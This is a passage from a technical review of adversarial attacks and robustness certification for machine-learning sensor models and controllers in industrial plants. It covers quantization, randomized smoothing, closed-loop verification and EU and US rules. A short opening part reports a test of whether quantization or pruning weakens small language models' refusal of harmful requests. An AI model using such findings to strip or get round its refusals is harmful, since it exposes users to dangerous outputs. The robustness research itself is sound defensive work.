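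Huang and colleagues ran a different experiment. On a cloud graphics processor, they gave six small language models ten harmful requests each and counted the refusals. After quantization to 4 bits, one model refused one fewer request, two refused one more, and three refused the same number. One of those three was already a 4-bit version in the first test. In total, the models refused 47 of 60 requests before quantization and 48 afterwards. Quantization did not appear to weaken the models, but ten requests per model are too few to rule out a modest effect.

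They also warn about attacks that flip individual bits in a device's memory. Flipping one bit of a 4-bit number can change its sign, turning 3 into −5. They contrast this with a 32-bit floating-point number, where a flip in the mantissa, the part that holds the digits, usually changes the value little. But flipping the highest bit of the exponent can turn 0.5 into about 10³⁸, so the comparison doesn't show that low-precision numbers are more vulnerable to bit flips in general.

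Huang and colleagues argue that pruning, which removes small weights, can destroy the few connections responsible for refusing harmful requests. *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024), which they cite, says in its subtitle that pruning increases resistance to such requests. The effect probably depends on the model and on how much of it the developer removes.

Pruning might make little difference to a sensor model's robustness. In the fifty-sensor detector, changing every reading by 0.02 shifts the score by 0.1. Dropping 25 sensors and leaving the other weights alone halves the attacker's maximum shift to 0.05. If retraining doubles the remaining weights to compensate, the maximum shift returns to 0.1, and an attacker who controls only a few of the remaining sensors can produce the same shift as before by changing each reading half as much.

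### From photographs to vibration

Apart from the language-model test, all the measurements in this section come from image classification, and all three studies that produced them used CIFAR-10. Costa and Pinto chose images partly because people can see the effect of a perturbation. The benchmark they drew on, MLPerf Tiny, also includes networks for sound, which would be closer to machine monitoring.

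Researchers have attacked models that read vibration data, but tests of these models on real microcontrollers are hard to find, as are tests of models that read electric current or pressure. *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis* (2021) reports that changes too small to notice can fool a model that diagnoses faults from vibration. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (2021) applies FGSM to bearing vibration recorded at 12,000 samples per second and uses a surrogate model to compute the perturbations.

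Image tests make it difficult to predict how well such attacks would work on sensor readings rounded to 8 bits. Suppose an accelerometer's scale runs from −16 to +16 g to record violent shocks. Each step is then about 0.125 g, and a healthy machine that vibrates between −0.5 and +0.5 g uses only eight of the 255 steps. Rounding would often erase a perturbation of 0.05 g, a tenth of the normal amplitude, but it could also erase the faint signs of a failing bearing. A developer who noticed this would choose a narrower scale, and the same perturbation would then cover more steps and survive.

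Vibration models also rely on properties such as frequency, regular repetition and the sharpness of peaks. A tiny change repeated at the right frequency might affect the model more than its size suggests, even if rounding removes it from most samples. Running the Square, Boundary and transfer attacks on a quantized vibration model would show whether the image results apply to vibration data. The test would need recordings at their original precision, because data already rounded to 8 bits would hide the effect of readings that fall between steps.

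### Little memory and few updates

Defences that change only how a network is trained suit microcontrollers best, because the finished network is no larger or slower. Costa and Pinto used adversarial training with PGD at full precision, then quantized the networks. The 8-bit CIFAR-10 network kept 73.2% accuracy under transferred AutoAttack perturbations, compared with 9.8% without adversarial training. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 87.5% to 81.8%. This drop was larger for person detection, from 91.0% to 78.5%, and negligible for coffee plants.

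Even after this training, how robust a network appeared depended on the attack. Under the Boundary attack, the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network kept 79.5% accuracy, almost as high as on clean inputs, while the full-precision version fell to 18.5%. GeoDA, which also uses only the predicted label, reduced both to 13.0%. Against the 8-bit network, GeoDA needed perturbations about two and a half times as large as before the training, so the training had made the network harder to fool, but by much less than the Boundary result suggests.

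Defences that clean or check the input at run time take more resources. Feature squeezing reduces the number of colours, smooths the image and compares the network's outputs with and without these changes, so the network must run twice. Pixel Defend puts a generative network in front of the classifier to remove perturbations. That network grows so quickly with image size that Costa and Pinto could test it only on CIFAR-10, the dataset with their smallest images. In tests where the attacker had not prepared for these defences, both worked well against small perturbations and poorly against large ones.

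Several defences from earlier sections have the same problem. A chip with room for one 100-kilobyte network may not fit DODEM's second forecaster, let alone its detector. A range limit or a mass balance needs only a few numbers and multiplications. But a mass balance works only if the device receives all the readings involved, and a vibration sensor on a single motor usually doesn't.

Many devices also keep the model they were sold with. Huckelberry and colleagues note that updating firmware, the software built into a device, is difficult or impossible for many embedded systems. If the model cannot be updated, a surrogate extracted once can stay useful to an attacker for as long as the product is in service, and new defences cannot be installed. Buyers can ask before installation whether the manufacturer can replace the model remotely and whether the device accepts only updates digitally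 signed by the manufacturer.

For devices already in use, it is more practical to put a defence on the gateway, which usually has more memory and is easier to update. The gateway could compare readings from neighbouring sensors or run a larger model on the same signal, but the device would have to send at least some raw readings along with its model's output. A battery-powered vibration sensor might have enough battery to send one second of data every hour. That second should be chosen at random, because an attacker who knew the schedule could stop falsifying the signal for that second.

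## What a robustness claim means, and what rules require

A supplier who calls a detector or controller robust may be making any of three claims, and each leaves something open.

| Claim | What the tester did | What the claim leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model withstood the attacks tried | Ran a list of known attacks, such as FGSM and PGD | Any attack that was not on the list |
| The model withstood an adaptive attacker | Designed attacks with full knowledge of the defence | An attacker with better ideas than the tester |
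| No perturbation within a stated limit changes the output beyond a stated bound | Proved it mathematically (a certificate) | Larger or different changes, and any difference between the model in the proof and the one in use |

Most defence tests in the earlier sections support only the claim in the top row. The DODEM tests, for instance, included attacks on its forecaster but none designed to evade its detector.

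### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs for a particular defence. Defensive distillation, an early defence for image classifiers, shows why such tests matter. As Schott and colleagues describe it, a second network learns to reproduce the first network's output probabilities instead of just its final answers, which should give it smoother decision boundaries. The method cut the success rate of the attacks then in use from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner later designed attacks that succeeded against distilled networks every time. The networks' output probabilities were so close to 0 or 1 that gradients almost vanished (a case of gradient masking). Their attacks avoided this problem by using the values that the network converts into probabilities.

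An adaptive attacker in a plant often has to fool both a forecaster and a detector at the same time. Anand and Pappas assume an attacker who knows both models, the alarm threshold and the historical data, and whose only constraint is the detector. With some forecasters, such an attacker can make a false signal keep growing while the detector's score stays close to zero. A test restricted to perturbations with a small norm would exclude this attack.

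An adaptive test can show that a defence fails, but it can't show that no attack will succeed. That takes a proof.

### Interval bounds

Interval bounds are the simplest way to get a certificate. The tester passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Take a network with one neuron,

y = 3 · max(0, 2x − 1),

and a reading of x = 0.6 that an attacker can change by up to 0.05.

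1. The reading lies between 0.55 and 0.65.
2. So 2x − 1 lies between 0.1 and 0.3.
3. Both ends are positive, so taking the maximum with 0 changes nothing.
4. Multiplying by 3 puts y between 0.3 and 0.9.

If the detector raises an alarm whenever y exceeds 0.25, no change of up to 0.05 can prevent the alarm. If the threshold is 0.5, there is no certificate. In this case an attack also exists, because a false reading of 0.55 lowers y to 0.3.

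With more neurons, the calculated range is often too wide. Suppose a controller computes

y = max(0, 2x − 1) − max(0, x − 0.5)

from the same reading, and y must never be negative. The first term lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and the second between 0.05 and 0.15, so interval bounds put y between −0.05 and 0.25. The true range is only 0.05 to 0.15. The lower bound of −0.05 would require x to be 0.55 in one term and 0.65 in the other at the same moment.

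Splitting the range of x in two gives tighter bounds on y. For x between 0.55 and 0.60, interval bounds put y between 0 and 0.15, and for x between 0.60 and 0.65, between 0.05 and 0.20. Neither range for y includes a negative value, which proves the requirement. This method is called branch and bound. Splitting each of the 204 readings in the SWaT window once would produce 2²⁰⁴ pieces, so verification programs have to choose their splits carefully. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) explains that the leading programs also replace plain ranges with linear formulas in x, which account for both terms using the same reading.

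### Randomized smoothing and its cost

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the inside of the network. The program adds random noise to the readings, runs the model, repeats this many times and takes the most common answer. A small perturbation shifts the noisy inputs only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. *Position* (2025), a paper whose full title states that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, gives the certified radius as

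r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a cautiously low estimate of the winning answer's share of the votes, and p₂ is a high estimate of the runner-up's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64, which means no perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.64 can change the answer.

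The L2 norm covers the whole window of data, so the same certificate allows much smaller changes per reading as the window grows. If an attacker spreads a perturbation of 0.64 evenly over 50 readings from one sensor, each reading changes by 0.09. If the attacker spreads it evenly over 50 readings from each of 50 sensors, each reading changes by only 0.013.

The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, so the device has to run the model many times, typically a thousand, for every decision. On the slowest microcontroller board that Huckelberry and colleagues timed, one query of an image classifier took about a quarter of a second, so a single decision would take about four minutes.

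More runs also bring diminishing returns. Even if all 1,000 runs agree, the tester can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the true share of the winning answer is at least 99.3%. With σ = 0.5 and two possible answers, this limits the radius to 1.23. Using 10,000 runs would raise the limit to only 1.60.

*RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to estimate the voting share in one pass instead of thousands of runs. The method calibrates these estimates on earlier data so that they err on the low side. It works best when many inputs share the same model and noise level, as they do for a sensor that runs all day. If conditions at the plant drift from those in the calibration data, the estimates may be too high. A small chip would also need room for both networks.

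### Certificates for sensor time series

*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) applies randomized smoothing to anomaly detectors. The method runs a detector on 1,000 noisy copies of a 50-row window and uses the median anomaly score. When the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.5, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.25 can lower the median no further than the 31st percentile of the unperturbed window's noisy scores. If that percentile is still above the alarm threshold, no such perturbation can prevent the alarm.

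They argue that the L2 norm is a poor measure for time series, because delaying a signal by one step can produce a large L2 distance although its shape is the same. Dynamic time warping (DTW) first lines up the two series, allowing small shifts in time, and then measures the remaining distance. Liu and colleagues convert the L2 radius r into a DTW radius e:

e = √(M² + r² − R²) − M.

For each reading, the method finds the largest difference between it and any reading up to four steps away. M is the largest of these differences in the window, and R is the square root of the sum of their squares. If r is no larger than R, the DTW radius is zero, so a signal that varies a lot from one second to the next gets no certificate.

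The published radii may be too large. Liu and colleagues report DTW radii of up to 2.35 with 1,000 runs and σ = 0.5, but the L2 radius can't exceed 1.23 with these settings, and the conversion can only reduce it. The conversion formula also appears not to cover attacks that spread a change over several rows. For those attacks, the same reasoning supports a radius of only r − R. For a window of two readings that differ by 1, with r = 2, the formula gives 0.73, while r − R is 0.59.

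The table shows some of their results at σ = 0.5, subject to that caution. The certified share is the proportion of inputs with a radius above zero.

| Data | Detector | F1, original | F1, smoothed | Certified share | Mean DTW radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | TimesNet | 0.778 | 0.550 | 99.1% | 0.120 |
| Water | DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 99.5% | 0.189 |
| Spacecraft (MSL) | COUTA | 0.911 | 0.706 | 55.9% | 0.057 |
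| Single signal (UCR-1) | COUTA | 0.672 | 0.949 | 69.4% | 0.177 |
| Credit cards | COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 99.9% | 0.232 |

The credit-card detector is useless even though it has the highest certified share. A certificate shows only that an answer won't change, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be certified on every input. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (2026) uses a better measure, certified accuracy, which counts an input only if the model classifies it correctly and its certified radius is large enough.

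Point adjustment also inflates the F1 scores. It credits a detector with every row of an anomaly if the detector flags just one of them. An alarm in the last second of an hour-long attack would count the same as one in the first second.

Liu and colleagues also ran a DTW-based attack with a budget of 1.0, far above the mean certified radii in the table. On the water data, the attack cut the unsmoothed COUTA detector's F1 score from 0.516 to 0.240, while the smoothed detector scored 0.525 under attack. This result is encouraging, but it does not guarantee robustness to other attacks of that size.

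Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on random samples. Liu and colleagues set this chance at one in 1,000, so a plant that checked a new window every second could expect up to 86 invalid certificates a day. An invalid certificate does harm only if an attacker exploits that window.

### Verifying a controller together with its plant

Closed-loop verification follows all possible states of the plant from step to step, because a certificate for a controller's output at one moment doesn't show where the plant will end up. In the room from the section on learned controllers, with bk = 0.5 and a thermometer error of up to 0.1 degrees, a deviation from the target of at most D becomes at most 0.5D + 0.05 one step later. If the room starts within 0.2 degrees of its target, it is within 0.15 degrees after one step and 0.125 after two, and it is never more than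 0.2 degrees away.

With a neural controller, the exact set of reachable states is usually too complex to compute. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how to calculate a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set contains no dangerous states, the system is safe. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because the plant may be unable to reach the dangerous states in the set. The overestimate can also accumulate from one step to the next.

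Akinwande and colleagues tested their program, CLIPPER, on 12 standard problems. Four had safety requirements that turned out to be false. CLIPPER proved the requirements for six of the other eight, more than any of the five programs they compared it with. It ran on one workstation with a consumer graphics card.

| System | State variables | Neurons in hidden layers | Period covered | Time to prove |
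|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 100 | 5 s | 0.5 s |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 192 | 3 s | 3.5 s |
| Car driving to a goal | 4 | 500 | 10 s | 79 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 865 s |
| Same robot, adversarially trained | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 106 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 5 s | Not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 s | Not proved |

The largest system with a proof had six state variables, compared with 51 sensors and actuators in SWaT, and no proof covered more than 20 seconds. A proof for a tank that takes hours to fill would need much longer time steps or many more of them. The adversarially trained robot controller was about eight times faster to verify than the ordinary one, so adversarial training may be worthwhile even where it adds little robustness by itself.

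In all 12 problems, the controller reads the true state of the system, and almost all the uncertainty is in the starting state. These proofs therefore don't cover an attacker who falsifies sensor readings.

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) cover false readings in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They verified a simulated rover that drives at 1 metre per second toward a goal behind an obstacle. Its controller has two hidden layers of 128 neurons, and the readings can be wrong by up to 0.5 metres in each direction and 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in heading. For every point on a grid of positions and headings, the method computes whether any sequence of errors within these limits could cause a collision.

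The calculation took about 27 seconds on one graphics card and covered up to 2.5 seconds of driving. NNV 2.0, an established program, took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and the region it marked as possibly unsafe was two to three times as large. But a grid becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. With 100 points per variable, the rover's three variables need a million grid points, and six variables would need a trillion.

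Lin and colleagues also used random testing on a related rover controller, simulating 10,000 drives from each starting point. The results barely changed after the first thousand drives, but the test still missed many unsafe starting points that the exact calculation found, because random errors seldom push in the worst direction at every step.

The error limits themselves need justification. Lin and colleagues studied an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, and based the limits on its vision network's errors on test images. They proved that the aircraft is safe as long as the errors stay within limits that covered 99.68% of those seen in testing. This result gives little assurance against an attacker, who would look for an image that produces an unusually large error.

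Some researchers now design the controller and its proof together. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, search for cases that violate the condition they want to prove and train on those cases. In their simulations, the certified region was up to 78 times larger than with a conventional method. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) starts with a finished controller, uses the failed parts of a proof to find where the controller needs correcting, builds in the corrections and verifies it again.

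### What a convincing test would report

A proof or test result is useful to a plant operator only if its conditions match the plant's. The table shows what a report should include, using a made-up example of a model that warns when a tank is about to overflow.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Signals the attacker can change | The level and inflow readings, which pass through the same gateway, but not the outflow reading |
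| Physical constraints | False readings must satisfy the tank's mass balance to within 2 litres per minute |
| Preprocessing | False readings pass through the same filtering, scaling and rounding as real ones |
| Hardware | The tester attacked the 8-bit model on the installed gateway |
| False-alarm rate | One false alarm per week at the threshold used in the attack test |
| Physical consequence | In the worst case, 300 litres overflowed before a separate float switch stopped the pump |

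A model can look weaker or stronger than it is if the test gives the attacker access to the wrong set of sensors or leaves out the plant's invariant checks.

The hardware matters because a certificate for a full-precision network doesn't automatically apply to its 8-bit version. Rounding changes the function the network computes, so the tester must either include the rounding in the proof or verify the 8-bit network itself.

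A detector may have a low false-alarm rate only because its threshold is high, which also lets larger attacks go undetected. Suppose the detector's scores during normal operation follow a bell curve. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% means raising the threshold from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations above the average. An attacker can then push the score about a third further above the average before the alarm goes off. If a supplier quotes a false-alarm rate for one threshold and attack results for another, the two figures don't describe the same detector.

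The physical consequence is the hardest item to measure, because it requires a simulator or a test on real equipment. It is also the easiest for operators to compare with their own safety limits. A supplier who has tested the model only on recorded data can still report how long it failed to raise an alarm, and an engineer can work out how much water would flow in during that time.

### What laws and official guidance require

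Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against data poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model fail (adversarial examples or model evasion). Suppliers of systems that keep learning in use must also limit the risk that biased outputs are used in later training. The article doesn't specify a perturbation size, an attack to test or a minimum robust accuracy.

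Under the Act, high-risk systems include AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's introductory recitals exclude components intended solely for cybersecurity. A model that monitors water pressure to protect people or pipes would therefore probably count as high-risk, but an anomaly detector that looks only for intruders might not. Much of the research on attacks nevertheless concerns these detectors.

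The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as water and power supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation.

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Where the risks call for it, a machine's control system must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or deliberate corruption. The regulation requires an independent assessment for certain safety components that use machine learning and can change their own behaviour. It sets no numerical test of whether such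 a component resists false readings.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products more broadly, including many sensors and gateways, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must protect data and commands from unauthorized changes and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The update requirement could help with devices whose models can't currently be replaced. Protecting data should make network attacks harder, but it doesn't stop physical interference with a sensor. This law sets no robustness threshold either.

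In the United States, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary. It lists adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against evasion that have proved resilient, and describes their trade-offs in accuracy and computation. It gives testers a common vocabulary but doesn't set a minimum level of robustness.

The guidance most specific to industrial plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA published in December 2025 with agencies from Australia and other partner countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use justifies them, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. They also warn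 against letting language models make safety decisions. The principles are voluntary and set no measurable robustness threshold.

A single threshold for all plants would be hard to justify, because a 2% error may be harmless in one reading and dangerous in another. A threshold for one type of equipment would be more practical. A rule for tanks, for example, could require that no false level reading within a stated limit can cause an overflow. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could lead to such rules. Article 13 already requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of robustness the supplier tested it for. Operators who buy a system before these duties apply can ask for the same information, and the test conditions, in the purchase contract.
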